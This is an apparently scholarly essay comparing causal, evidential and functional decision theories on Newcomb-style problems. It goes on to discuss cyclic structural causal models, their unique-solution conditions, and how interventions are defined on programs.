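In the physical graph, a CDT agent's choice depends on when it can rewrite its own code. Soares and Fallenstein observe that if it can do so before someone copies it, it will make itself cooperate, because the change will cause the copy to cooperate too. If it can do so only after the copying, it leaves its code unchanged and defects. A logical node belongs to no particular time, so an agent that sets it cooperates in both cases.

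Yudkowsky's argument for such nodes starts from uncertainty about arithmetic. One calculator in Mongolia and another on Neptune are about to multiply 678 by 987. An observer has inspected every transistor in both machines but has not done the sum. She has heard that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and gives each a probability of 50%. In an ordinary causal graph, knowing the full physical state of both machines makes the two displays independent. The probability that Mongolia shows the first number and Neptune the second would be 25%, when it should be almost zero. The factory that built both calculators does not explain the correlation, because the observer already knows everything it contributed to their present state.

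Yudkowsky therefore adds an unobserved node for the result of the multiplication, with an arrow to each display. The node represents the observer's uncertainty about what follows from facts she already knows, so a logically omniscient observer would not need it. Yudkowsky does not mean that an abstract number physically affects the machines.

*Timeless decision theory* treats the agent's own decision as the output of such a computation. Yudkowsky's example is Andy, whose mind runs on a computer. At 7 a.m. the predictor copies Andy, shows the copy the two boxes in a simulation, and fills the real box according to the copy's choice. Andy himself chooses at 8 a.m. A logical node for the output of Andy's computation has arrows to both the copy's choice and Andy's.

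A causal decision theorist watching Andy would use the copy's choice to predict his. Yudkowsky asks why she should adopt a different graph when she makes the choice herself. She can reply that she uses the same graph for a different purpose, to evaluate an intervention on the 8 o'clock choice alone. That answers the charge of inconsistency, but she is still basing her choice on a situation she knows to be impossible, in which one computation gives two different results.

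Yudkowsky and Soares use a version of Death in Damascus to show how this can lead CDT to a bad decision. Death predicts perfectly, surviving is worth $1,000,000, and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000. For a dollar, the man can buy a coin whose tosses Death cannot foresee, which would give him an even chance of surviving. At the equilibrium that Joyce recommends, CDT treats Death's location as independent of the man's choice and values each city at about $499,500. It values the coin at a dollar less, so he declines it and dies. An agent that models the prediction as varying with its choice would value staying at nothing and the coin at $499,499. This seems a much stronger objection to CDT than Newcomb's problem, because here the CDT agent refuses its only real chance of surviving and nobody is rewarding irrationality.

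### Functional decision theory

FDT develops this idea into a formula. Let M be the agent's probabilities, G its graph and x what it has observed. The agent chooses the act a that maximises

E[U | do(FDT(M, G, x) = a)]

where FDT(M, G, x) is a node for the output of the agent's own procedure on those inputs. The name of the node mentions the model that contains it. This is harmless, because a model can include a description of itself in the same way that a program can rebuild its own text, and the agent doesn't need to know the node's value in advance. If the agent observes y instead of x, it sets the node FDT(M, G, y) and does not condition on y. MacDermott and colleagues simplify this by having the agent set its whole decision rule in a logical graph.

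FDT does not treat everything correlated with an agent's choice as depending on it. Cheryl's potassium deficiency makes her more likely to eat a banana and to get a migraine, but the deficiency does not calculate what she will decide. In her graph, the logical node has an arrow to the banana but not to the migraine, so FDT, like CDT, recommends eating the banana. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about the *smoking lesion*, which causes both a fondness for smoking and cancer. EDT and CDT can reuse their models of Newcomb's problem here by relabelling the variables, but FDT needs a different graph.

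They support this distinction by asking what a CDT agent would commit to beforehand. Before the predictor examines it, the agent would gladly commit to taking one box, but it would see no point in committing not to smoke. They also admit that the lesion problem is badly confused, because if everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke and there would be no correlation.

They prefer a case that Soares and Fallenstein devised, which they call *XOR blackmail*. A homeowner hears a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest and perfect predictor finds out whether this is true, and sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if exactly one of these statements holds:

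- There are no termites, and she will pay on receiving the letter.
- There are termites, and she will not pay on receiving the letter.

The letter explains all this. If the homeowner follows EDT, she pays, because given the letter, paying means there are no termites and she loses $1,000, while refusing means she loses $1,000,000. If she follows CDT or FDT, she refuses, because neither her act nor the procedure behind it affects the termites. If the rumour has a 1% chance of being true, a homeowner who always pays when she gets the letter loses $10,990 on average, and one who always refuses loses $10,000.

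### Six theories on three problems

MacDermott and colleagues classify decision theories by two questions. Does the theory condition, intervene in a physical graph, or intervene in a logical graph? And does it choose an act after taking account of the observation ("updateful") or choose a rule without doing so ("updateless")? The answers give six theories:

| Theory | What it evaluates | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Copies |
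|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Conditioning on the act | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Setting the act, physical graph | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | Setting the act, logical graph | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | Conditioning on the rule | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | Setting the rule, physical graph | One box | One box | Defect |
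| FDT | Setting the rule, logical graph | One box | One box | Cooperate |

All three updateless theories take one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem, so a logical graph is unnecessary there. The graph matters only in the game between copies, where updateless CDT defects. Being updateless makes no difference in that game because the players observe nothing before they choose.

Updateful FDT seems to be new. Its graph reverses the arrow from the rule to the act, so that choosing an act logically affects the rule. MacDermott and colleagues expect it to disagree with EDT about XOR blackmail.

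Updateless EDT and FDT give the same answers throughout the table. MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since it needs no logical graph and seems to differ from FDT only in doubtful cases like the smoking lesion. Updateless EDT also recommends refusing to pay in XOR blackmail, if the homeowner's rule gives no evidence about termites. This seriously challenges the need for logical nodes, although updateless EDT still needs a probability for each payoff given rules that the agent will not follow.

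### Where would a logical graph come from?

Judea Pearl and others have developed methods for inferring causal graphs from observation and experiment, but nobody has a comparable method for logical graphs. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. MacDermott and colleagues say we cannot yet explain how an FDT agent could, even in principle, learn what it needs to know. An experimenter can randomly assign acts to people, but she cannot change a computation's output everywhere it runs and see what else changes.

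Soares and Fallenstein give an example whose graph is easy to draw by hand. An opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. In the graph, the opponent's act has two parents, the agent's algorithm and a random variable. Cooperating is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 11 = 3, so the agent cooperates. But no known procedure would produce this graph from a description of the molecules in the two machines. Such a procedure would have to identify which physical processes run the agent's algorithm and how every other algorithm depends on it.

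CDT has a milder form of this problem. Its graph represents the agent's act as a single node, though many transistors or neurons produce it. Such a graph may miss the effect in Soares and Fallenstein's example of a machine that might overheat if it chose an act that took more computation. But a causal theorist who suspects such an effect can run the machine and measure its temperature.

Even when the graph is complete, setting a logical node can mean assuming something mathematically false, which was Schwarz's objection to FDT. The graph still determines what would follow, because its arrows specify what changes and what stays fixed. But the arrows themselves need a justification that logic alone cannot provide.

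Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the difficulty is technical, not philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow from an unproved conjecture, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent has the narrower task of working out how a predictor's forecast of it would change, which people do fairly well in daily life. The analogy is good for an agent that has not yet worked out its output, but weaker for one that has. By their own account, an FDT agent facing Newcomb's problem should be nearly certain that it will take one box. It then has to evaluate taking both boxes as something it almost knows to be impossible, whereas mathematicians usually stop exploring a conjecture once they know it is false.

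The agent could try to avoid the contradiction by asking what would happen if it used a different procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor has forecast the procedure the agent actually uses. To keep the forecast and the act matched, the agent would have to imagine every predictor of the actual procedure behaving as if that procedure gave the other one's output, which brings back the original problem. This reply works if the prediction has already been made. But if the agent had acquired the other procedure before the predictor studied it, ordinary causation would have changed the prediction without contradiction.

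Yudkowsky himself has doubts about using Bayesian networks for mathematics. If A causes B, B causes C, and C causes D, someone who knows A may still learn a lot about D from observing C. But if A *implies* B, B implies C, and C implies D, then knowing A is enough to establish D. Bayesian networks handle causal chains well but handle chains of implication badly. For a predictor that only approximates the agent's reasoning, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the agent's computation to the prediction and attaches a probability of error. He calls his reasons for this somewhat ad hoc, and leaves it to others to develop a decision theory that doesn't depend on causal networks.

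### Spohn's reflexive models

Some theorists represent the source of the decision as an ordinary physical cause. Wolfgang Spohn, who denied that deliberating agents have probabilities for their own options, did this in *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion* (2012). An ordinary decision model contains the agent's possible acts and their consequences. Spohn's *reflexive* model adds the decision situation (the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions) as a cause of the act. If the situation also causes the prediction, a follower of CDT can compare the effects of being in different situations, and so take one box.

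Soares and Fallenstein credit Spohn with independently arriving at the idea of choosing the output of one's decision algorithm. Spohn's node represents the agent's intentions, which makes it much easier to interpret than a logical node, because a person could have had other intentions. But a state of mind can cause a prediction only if it exists before the prediction. A two-boxer will say that she decides later, in front of the boxes, and that by then her earlier intentions are a fact about the past.

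### Sjölander's equations

Sjölander adds two variables to a structural equation model: the decision theory T that an agent follows, and the agent's subjective model of the world. Other characteristics, such as age, sex and education, can influence both. Let A be 1 if the agent takes both boxes and 0 otherwise, and let P be 1 if the predictor expects both and 0 otherwise. With the usual sums, the payoff is

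U = 1,000 × A + 1,000,000 × (1 − P)

There is no arrow between A and P. But there can be one from T to P, because a person's decision theory may show in her eye movements or brain activity, which the predictor can observe.

Sjölander then asks which theory a policymaker should promote, for instance through education, to give people the highest average payoff. Suppose that the predictor is accurate enough for followers of EDT to take one box. Followers of CDT take both. Let Δ be the amount by which the probability of P = 1 would rise if everyone followed CDT instead of EDT. The average payoff under CDT minus the average under EDT is then

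1,000 − 1,000,000 × Δ

so CDT does better if Δ is below 0.001. If the predictor goes only by age, sex and education, Δ is zero and CDT does better by $1,000. If Δ is 0.98, EDT does better by $979,000.

Lewis's reliability threshold of 0.5005 corresponds to the same difference of 0.001. A predictor that reliable predicts two-boxing 50.05% of the time when the agent takes both boxes and 49.95% of the time when she takes one. Lewis's figure describes a correlation between act and prediction, while Sjölander's describes the effect of changing people's decision theory. The two can differ greatly, since a predictor who relied on nationality might be very accurate and still make the same predictions after people changed their theory. Distinguishing correlation from effect in this way seems a better way to classify Newcomb problems than considering only the predictor's accuracy.

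Sjölander also proposes *personal decision theory*, under which each agent chooses what would be best for that agent, not what would be best on average in the population. Suppose 70% of people would be better off smoking and 30% worse off. If everyone follows CDT and knows these figures, everyone smokes and 70% of them benefit. If everyone follows personal decision theory and knows their own case, everyone does what is best for them. Sjölander proves that no theory has a higher average payoff than personal decision theory if agents' models are correct and their theory affects the payoff only through their acts. Newcomb's problem violates the second condition whenever T influences P. An agent following personal decision theory takes both boxes there and, on Sjölander's assumptions, does exactly as well as one following CDT.

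None of this requires a logical node, because teaching people a decision theory has ordinary causal effects. But the result concerns what a policymaker should teach, so a two-boxer can agree that people would be richer if they had all learned EDT and still take both boxes herself. The model also assumes that agents act independently, so it does not cover the dilemma between copies.

### When does an act count as an intervention?

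CDT's answers depend on treating the agent's own choice as an intervention. Yudkowsky notes that medical researchers are wary of treating their own choices this way. Suppose someone wants to test whether wet pavements cause rain and chooses when to pour out the water. He may wait until a shower has passed, and his choices will then be correlated with the weather. Researchers toss a coin instead, because whatever determines how it lands is unrelated to what they are studying. A choice in Newcomb's problem is not independent in this way, since the predictor has studied what determines it.

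Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, find a more general difficulty. They prove that one natural interpretation of interventions is circular. Under this interpretation, an action counts as an intervention in a model if it changes the chosen variable as the intervention would and leaves the model's other mechanisms alone. Any causal network that fits the observed probabilities then passes every test, because one can always say that an action with an unexpected result was not the intervention in question. They also prove that no interpretation avoids the circularity while meeting a set of natural requirements.

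The circularity matters for a two-boxer who relies on the graph with a predisposition. Suppose she sees a thousand people take one box and find the million, and does the same herself. She can keep her graph by denying that any of these choices was an intervention. That may be true, but then the graph's predictions about interventions do not apply to any choice that she or the others made.

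## Loops in equations and loops in running programs

A predictor that forecasts an agent's act and then tells the agent the forecast creates a loop, which a Bayesian network cannot contain. Structural equations and programs can contain loops, but a loop means something different in each.

Let X be an agent's act and Y a forecast of it, each either 0 or 1. Suppose the forecast is accurate, so Y = X. A contrary agent reads the forecast and does the opposite, so X = 1 − Y, and the two equations have no solution. If the agent instead does whatever was forecast, then X = Y, and there are two solutions, X = Y = 0 and X = Y = 1. The order of the equations does not matter, because a solution must satisfy all of them at once.

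A program carries out its instructions in order. Here are the equations without a solution, written as instructions:

```
def react(y):
    x = 1 - y
    y = x
    return x, y
```

If y starts at 0, x becomes 1, then y becomes 1, and the program halts and returns 1 for both. These values don't satisfy X = 1 − Y, because the line `x = 1 - y` stores a value in x, and the equality need not hold after y changes. If y starts at 1, the program returns 0 for both. If the first line is changed to `x = y`, the program returns y's starting value for both.

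A program can also search for a solution by repeating a rule until the value stops changing:

```
def settle(rule, y):
    while rule(y) != y:
        y = rule(y)
    return y
```

If the rule is 1 − y, the value alternates between 0 and 1 and the program never halts. If the rule is y, the program halts at once and returns one of the two solutions. The starting value determines which one, but the equations don't include a starting value.

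Finally, each variable can be a procedure that calls the other:

```
def x(): return 1 - y()
def y(): return x()
```

Each procedure waits for the other, as two copies of `fair` did, so neither returns. Changing the first line to `return y()` gives the equations two solutions, but the program still runs forever.

### When cyclic equations have one solution

A structural equation model without loops always has exactly one solution, which can be found by calculating the variables in order from causes to effects. With a loop, no such order exists, and the model can have many solutions or none. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (Bongers, Forré and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of X = Y and Y = X, where the variables can be any real number. These equations are consistent with every probability distribution in which X and Y are equal. Changing the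 first equation to X = Y + 1 leaves no solution.

Interventions can also create or destroy solutions. In the contrary agent's equations, setting Y to 0 leaves X = 1 as the only solution. For the opposite effect, here is a simpler version of an example from Bongers and colleagues:

B = C + D + 1

C = −D

D = B

C cancels the effect of D on B, so the only solution is B = 1, C = −1, D = 1. Setting C to 1 stops the cancelling, and the equations then require B = D + 2 and D = B, which is impossible. Setting D to 1 as well restores a solution, with B = 3.

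Bongers and colleagues therefore define a class of *simple* models, in which every subset of the equations has exactly one solution whatever values the other variables take. A simple model stays simple under every intervention that sets variables to fixed values, and it always gives definite probabilities. All models without loops are simple, and so are some with loops.

Linear equations are easy to check. Let U and W be outside noise:

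X = aY + U

Y = bX + W

Substituting one equation into the other gives X = (U + aW)/(1 − ab), so there is exactly one solution unless ab = 1. With more variables, the matrix I − M must be invertible for there to be exactly one solution, where M contains the coefficients and I is the identity matrix. *Data-Driven and Cycle-Agnostic Covariate Selection for Nonparametric Causal Effect Estimation* (2026) uses this test to generate cyclic data.

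For equations in general, *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions* (Saha, Rathore and Garain, 2025) gives a sufficient condition for a model to be simple. The condition is that applying the equations once to any two settings of the variables always shrinks the distance between them by at least some fixed factor. Applying the equations repeatedly then leads to the solution from any starting point. With a = b = 0.5 and U = W = 1, both variables go from 0 to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2. With a = b = 2 there is also exactly one solution, at −1, but the same process goes from 0 to 1, 3, 7 and 15, moving further away from it. So even a unique solution may not show what a process following the equations would do.

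The condition is too strict for choices between two acts. If two variables can each only be 0 or 1, and changing one affects the other at all, the effect is at least as large as the change. Probabilities can change by smaller amounts, so they can meet the condition. The traffic forecast with f(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p meets it, which is why repeated forecasts approached the fixed point.

Some interventions adjust a variable's equation without replacing it, such as raising everyone's dose of a drug by 20%. Saha and colleagues prove that their models keep a unique solution if the adjustment multiplies the equation by a factor between −1 and 1 and adds any constant. A larger factor can leave the model with no solution or more than one. This happens, for example, when a = b = 0.5 and the equation for X is multiplied by 4, which makes ab = 1. *SCOUT* (2026), a method for inferring cyclic graphs from data,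 assumes that the equations shrink distances both before and after an intervention.

### Equilibria that no program can compute

Cyclic equations are often shorthand for a process in time, in which X today affects Y tomorrow and Y today affects X tomorrow. Such a process may never settle, even when the equations have solutions. For example, any equal values of X and Y solve the equations X = Y and Y = X, but if X starts at 0 and Y at 1, and each copies the other's previous value at every step, they swap values forever.

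Brulé (2019), in *Causal Programming*, proves that no program can calculate the long-run, or *equilibrium*, distribution of every such process. The proof builds a process that can carry out any computation. It uses a single number q to store a stack, a list of binary digits that changes only at the top. An empty stack is q = 0, and the operations on a digit b are

add b: new q = q/4 + (2b + 1)/4

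remove b: new q = 4q − (2b + 1)

Pushing a 1 onto an empty stack gives q = 3/4, and then pushing a 0 gives q = 7/16. The top digit is 1 if q is at least 3/4 and 0 if q is between 1/4 and 1/2, so a simple threshold can read it. Removing the 0 gives 4 × 7/16 − 1 = 3/4 again. Two such stacks and a finite set of states are enough to run any program. A general method for calculating equilibria would therefore also determine which programs halt, and no method can do that for every program.

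Brulé summarizes the trade-off as "Nonparametric, cyclic, complete: pick at most two." A model is nonparametric if it assumes nothing about the form of its equations, and cyclic if it contains loops. A method is complete if it finds an answer whenever one exists. Brulé's causal programming language, Whittemore, accepts only models without loops, so it can be guaranteed to find a formula for the effect of an intervention if one exists.

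The result is less discouraging for particular models. The stacks need numbers of unlimited precision, and Brulé notes that any noise in them eventually causes errors. If every variable has finitely many values, the process cannot simulate arbitrary programs. If a model has only one act and one forecast, and each can take two values, there are only four combinations to check.

### Holding variables fixed while a program runs

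In *From Programs to Causal Models*, Icard defines an intervention as an edit that makes the program first set the chosen variables to their new values and then ignore every later instruction to change them. Everything else runs as before. In a structural equation model, an intervention replaces the equation for the chosen variable with a constant, and one then looks for solutions to the new equations.

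The two kinds of intervention can give different answers. In Icard's example, Bea and Cam are neighbours of Alf. Each would help him if he were in trouble, but not if the other were already helping. Each looks once to see whether the other is there, and then prepares and sets off without looking again. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the program is:

```
def neighbours(A, B=0, C=0, D=0, E=0):
    if A == 1 and C == 0: D = 1    # Bea decides to help
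    if A == 1 and B == 0: E = 1    # Cam decides to help
    B = D                          # Bea goes
    C = E                          # Cam goes
    return B, C
```

A is 1 if Alf is in trouble. The two interventions proceed as follows:

| Instruction | Holding A = 1 | Holding A = 1 and B = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bea decides | D = 1 | D = 1 |
| Cam decides | E = 1 | E stays 0 |
| Bea goes | B = 1 | B stays 1 |
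| Cam goes | C = 1 | C = 0 |

If Alf were in trouble, both neighbours would go, but if Alf were in trouble *and* Bea were going, Cam would not go. Together, these break a rule called *composition*: if setting A would bring about both B and C, then setting A and B together would also bring about C. The rule holds in every structural equation model with unique solutions. Suppose B = 1 and C = 1 in the solution after setting A. Replacing the equation for B with B = 1 leaves that solution valid, because B was already 1 in it. If the new equations have only one solution, C is still 1.

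Treating the program's instructions as equations gives a third answer. The equations are B = D; C = E; D = 1 if and only if A = 1 and C = 0; and E = 1 if and only if A = 1 and B = 0. If A = 1, they have two solutions, one in which only Bea goes and one in which only Cam goes. The program's actual result, in which both go, is not a solution.

One objection is that "Bea is going" refers to two different times. Cam's decision depends on whether Bea is there when he looks, while the program's result says that she goes later. Using separate variables for the two times removes the conflict with composition. In *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models*, Ibeling and Icard (2018) accept this but think it excessive to require every model to state its times explicitly. People don't always know the order of events inside a program. An image generator asked for a cityscape might produce clouds and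 a blue sky, but produce no clouds when asked for a cityscape with a blue sky. This uncertainty is a good reason to want a logic for opaque programs, but a weaker reason to give up composition in decision problems like Newcomb's, which usually specify when the prediction happens.

Programs that may not halt create another difficulty. Ibeling and Icard count "if A, then B" as true when every halting run of the edited program ends with B, so if the edited program never halts, the conditional is true for every B. An agent that looked for the largest payoff in a true conditional of this kind would prefer any act that made the world program run forever, because that act, like a false premise, would "imply" any payoff. The agent could require that the edited program halt, but Ibeling and Icard prove that no program can decide in general whether an edited program halts with a given result.

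A small change to a program that makes random choices can affect whether it is certain to halt. Icard describes a race in which a tortoise starts one place ahead and moves one place per step. A hare moves on a quarter of the steps, by one to seven places, so it also averages one place per step. The program stops when the hare catches up, which happens with probability 1. If the tortoise were even slightly faster, the hare would have a positive probability of never catching up, and the probabilities of the possible outcomes would add up to less than 1. An agent that calculated expected utility with such a program would need to assign a value to never finishing.

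### Which graphs programs can have

A program has a causal graph even if nobody drew one. On Icard's definition, X is a *direct cause* of Y if changing X can change Y while every other variable is held fixed. In the neighbours' program, A is a direct cause of D and E, the two decisions. The graph also has a loop:

B → E → C → D → B

The program still halts after four instructions. A loop in the causal graph shows only that each variable can affect the next in some circumstances, not that the effects go round the loop in a single run.

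Icard proves that finding these arrows is only *semi-decidable*. A search that runs more and more pairs of interventions for longer and longer will eventually find a pair that shows an effect of X on Y, if there is one. If there is none, the search may continue forever. No method can avoid this, because for any program T, there is another program that runs T on X and stores the result in Y. In that program, X is a direct cause of Y only if T can give different results for different inputs, which no program can decide for every T.

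The graphs that programs can have are exactly the *computably enumerable* ones, meaning those whose arrows some program can list one by one, even if the list never ends. Icard uses such a list to construct a program with that graph. The program finds the first two variables that are not zero, uses the value of one of them to choose a direction, and waits for an arrow in that direction to appear in the list. It then copies one variable to the other. If the arrow never appears, the program copies nothing, so there is no effect.

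An agent that has only its predictor's code may therefore be able to confirm that one variable in the code affects another, but it has no general way to rule out an effect. If the code has a known time limit and its variables have finitely many values, the agent can check every case, given enough time.

### A time order makes the two agree

Ibeling and Icard (2019), in *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning*, prove that equations and programs are equivalent under certain restrictions. In the equation models, each variable has a time, which is a whole number, and depends only on earlier variables. A program must be able to calculate the times and the equations. There may be infinitely many variables. The simulation programs must be deterministic and meet these conditions:

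- The program writes each variable at most once, and eventually writes all of them under any computable intervention.
- A computable time order exists in which variables influence only later ones.
- Holding variables at the values they would have had anyway changes nothing else.

Every such equation model has a program that gives the same results under every computable intervention, and vice versa. To turn equations into a program, one writes a routine that calculates a variable by first calculating the earlier variables it needs. The routine may call itself many times, but it eventually stops because each call is for an earlier time. To turn a program into equations, one runs it with every variable except X held fixed and records what it writes to X. Repeating this for other values of the fixed variables gives the equation for X.

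The neighbours' program fails all three conditions, since it overwrites variables, has a loop of influence and breaks composition. Adding times repairs it:

D₁ = 1 if and only if A₀ = 1 and C₀ = 0

E₁ = 1 if and only if A₀ = 1 and B₀ = 0

B₂ = D₁

C₂ = E₁

If B₀ and C₀ are 0 and A₀ is 1, then B₂ and C₂ are both 1. Holding B₂ at 1 leaves C₂ at 1, as composition requires. Setting B₀ to 1 makes C₂ equal 0, but this is a different change from holding B₂ at 1.

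The agreement comes partly from the third condition on programs, which is close to assuming composition. The theorem is still useful because it shows that anyone who can put the variables of a decision problem in time order can use whichever representation is easier. It does not reconcile the two accounts of loops. Ibeling and Icard say equations and programs handle loops "in incompatible ways".

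### Recursion as a graph without cycles

A recursive program, one that calls itself, can have a causal graph without loops if each call gets its own part of the graph. For example:

```
def f(n):
    if n == 0: return 1
    return n * f(n - 1)
```

Each call becomes a block with a node for n, a node for the test "is n zero?" and a node for the result. The result also depends on the result of the next block, which is a copy with n reduced by 1. The graph has infinitely many blocks, but they are all alike, so it is enough to describe one block and how it connects to the next.

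Running f(5) uses six blocks, which return 1, 1, 2, 6, 24 and 120 for n = 0 to 5. Interventions work as they do in any causal graph. If we set the result of the block for n = 3 to 11, the block for n = 4 returns 44 and the block for n = 5 returns 220. The actual value of f(3) is 6, but the edited calculation is consistent, like a world program whose calls have been replaced with a constant.

A program can halt even when its unrolled graph is infinite. In this example, the test in the block for n = 0 selects the answer 1, so nothing below that block affects the result. An unrolled graph can also represent a computation that never finishes, which is useful for studying what a machine does partway through such a computation.

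But without a final block, unrolling can change the answer. Unrolling the procedures for X = 1 − Y and Y = X gives an endless chain:

X₀ = 1 − X₁, X₁ = 1 − X₂, X₂ = 1 − X₃, …

This chain has two solutions, 0, 1, 0, 1, … and 1, 0, 1, 0, …, although the original equations have none and the program never halts. Ibeling and Icard's time order excludes such chains. Its times are whole numbers with a first moment, so no variable can depend on an endless series of earlier ones.

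Repeating graphs might also help a learner that can look inside a machine instead of only watching its output. The learner could favour graphs that reuse the same block many times. This may not differ much from favouring short programs, because any program can run on a machine built from identical parts, and a graph of that machine would also repeat a lot. Preferring repetition might then change only the length of each description. Nobody has an established method for learning such graphs, though methods exist for small causal graphs without this repetition.

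Experiments on entangled particles also cast doubt on the claim that the universe is itself a causal graph, because they give correlations that no ordinary causal graph of local events can explain. One can put the state of the whole system into a single node, but the graph then no longer shows how separate parts affect each other. This problem hardly matters for graphs of computer programs.

### Programming languages with interventions

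*A Language for Counterfactual Generative Models* (Tavares, Koppel and colleagues, 2021) presents OmegaC, a programming language with recursion and a built-in do operator. The paper likens ordinary causal graphs to programs without branches or loops, which cannot represent an unlimited number of variables.

The do operator has to affect definitions that the program has already used. Suppose x = 0 and y = x + 1. Most languages store y as the number 1, so changing x afterwards has no effect on it. OmegaC stores the definition x + 1 along with the definition of x. To find what y would have been under do(x = −1), it changes x inside the stored definition and gets 0. Tavares and colleagues prove that the operator cannot be just an abbreviation for expressions already in the language.

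One program by Tavares and colleagues models a diabetic patient's blood sugar with a function that calls itself for each time step. The patient's state exists only inside the function, so the do operator cannot intervene on it. They therefore make every step pass the state through a second function, τ, which normally leaves it unchanged. To ask what would have happened if the patient had eaten more at a certain time, they replace τ in every call with a function that increases food only at that time.

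Researchers have not settled what an intervention should mean for some of these languages. *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge* (2026) shows that in the established versions of the languages ProbLog and LP-MLN, adding an effect that nobody has observed can change what the program implies about other variables. The paper proposes a new interpretation that avoids this.

### Setting a variable and changing a procedure

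The dilemma between copies shows what interventions on variables leave out. With variables for the two acts, the world program is:

```
first = S()
second = S()
return payoff(first, second)
```

Holding only `first` fixed makes defecting look better, as it does to a follower of CDT. Icard's definition also allows holding both variables at "cooperate", but it equally allows holding `first` at "defect" and `second` at "cooperate", which gives 11. The definition does not require the two variables to change together, because the procedure they share is not one of the variables.

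Changing every call requires a further operation that replaces the definition of S. OmegaC can do this because its do operator also works on function names. However, the replacement affects only calls that use the name S, so it misses a copy that runs different code, as in Nesov's example. The operation therefore helps an agent that already knows where its procedure runs, but does not help an agent find those places.

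The programmer could instead calculate S once, store the output in a variable, and copy that variable to both acts. Setting the new variable is an ordinary intervention and changes both acts, so the variable serves as a logical node. The old and new programs return the same payoff when nobody intervenes. The effect of an intervention therefore depends on how the program is written, as well as on what it returns.

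Icard remarks that programs blur the distinction between causal dependence and other kinds. "If the vase had dropped, it would have broken" is causal, while "if the vase had been turquoise, it would have been blue" is not, but a program can represent both in the same way. This is convenient for a theory like FDT, which needs to combine physical causes with the logical consequences of a procedure's output. But it does little to persuade a two-boxer, who objects that only causal consequences should count, because the program doesn't show which kind of dependence she should ignore.

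The direction of a logical dependence is also hard to justify. In one of Icard's programs, the number of students at an exam determines which students exist, but Icard notes that the number could have depended on the students instead. Physical causes have directions that experiments can reveal. For example, the equation relating voltage, current and resistance has no direction, but doubling the resistance halves the current if the supply keeps the voltage fixed, and doubles the voltage if the supply keeps the current fixed. No similar experiment can show whether one copy's output depends on the other's or the reverse.

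In Newcomb's problem, the better choice depends on whether the program calculates the prediction or the choice first. If the prediction is perfect, one program can calculate `prediction = S()` and then set `choice = prediction`, while another calculates `choice = S()` and then sets `prediction = choice`. Both return the same payoff when run unmodified. Holding `choice` fixed in the first program leaves the prediction unchanged, so taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. In the second program, the prediction follows the choice, so taking one box pays $999,000 more. A two-boxer can fairly say that only the first program has the events in the right order. A one-boxer can answer that both values come from S, whose output on a given input doesn't depend on when it runs.
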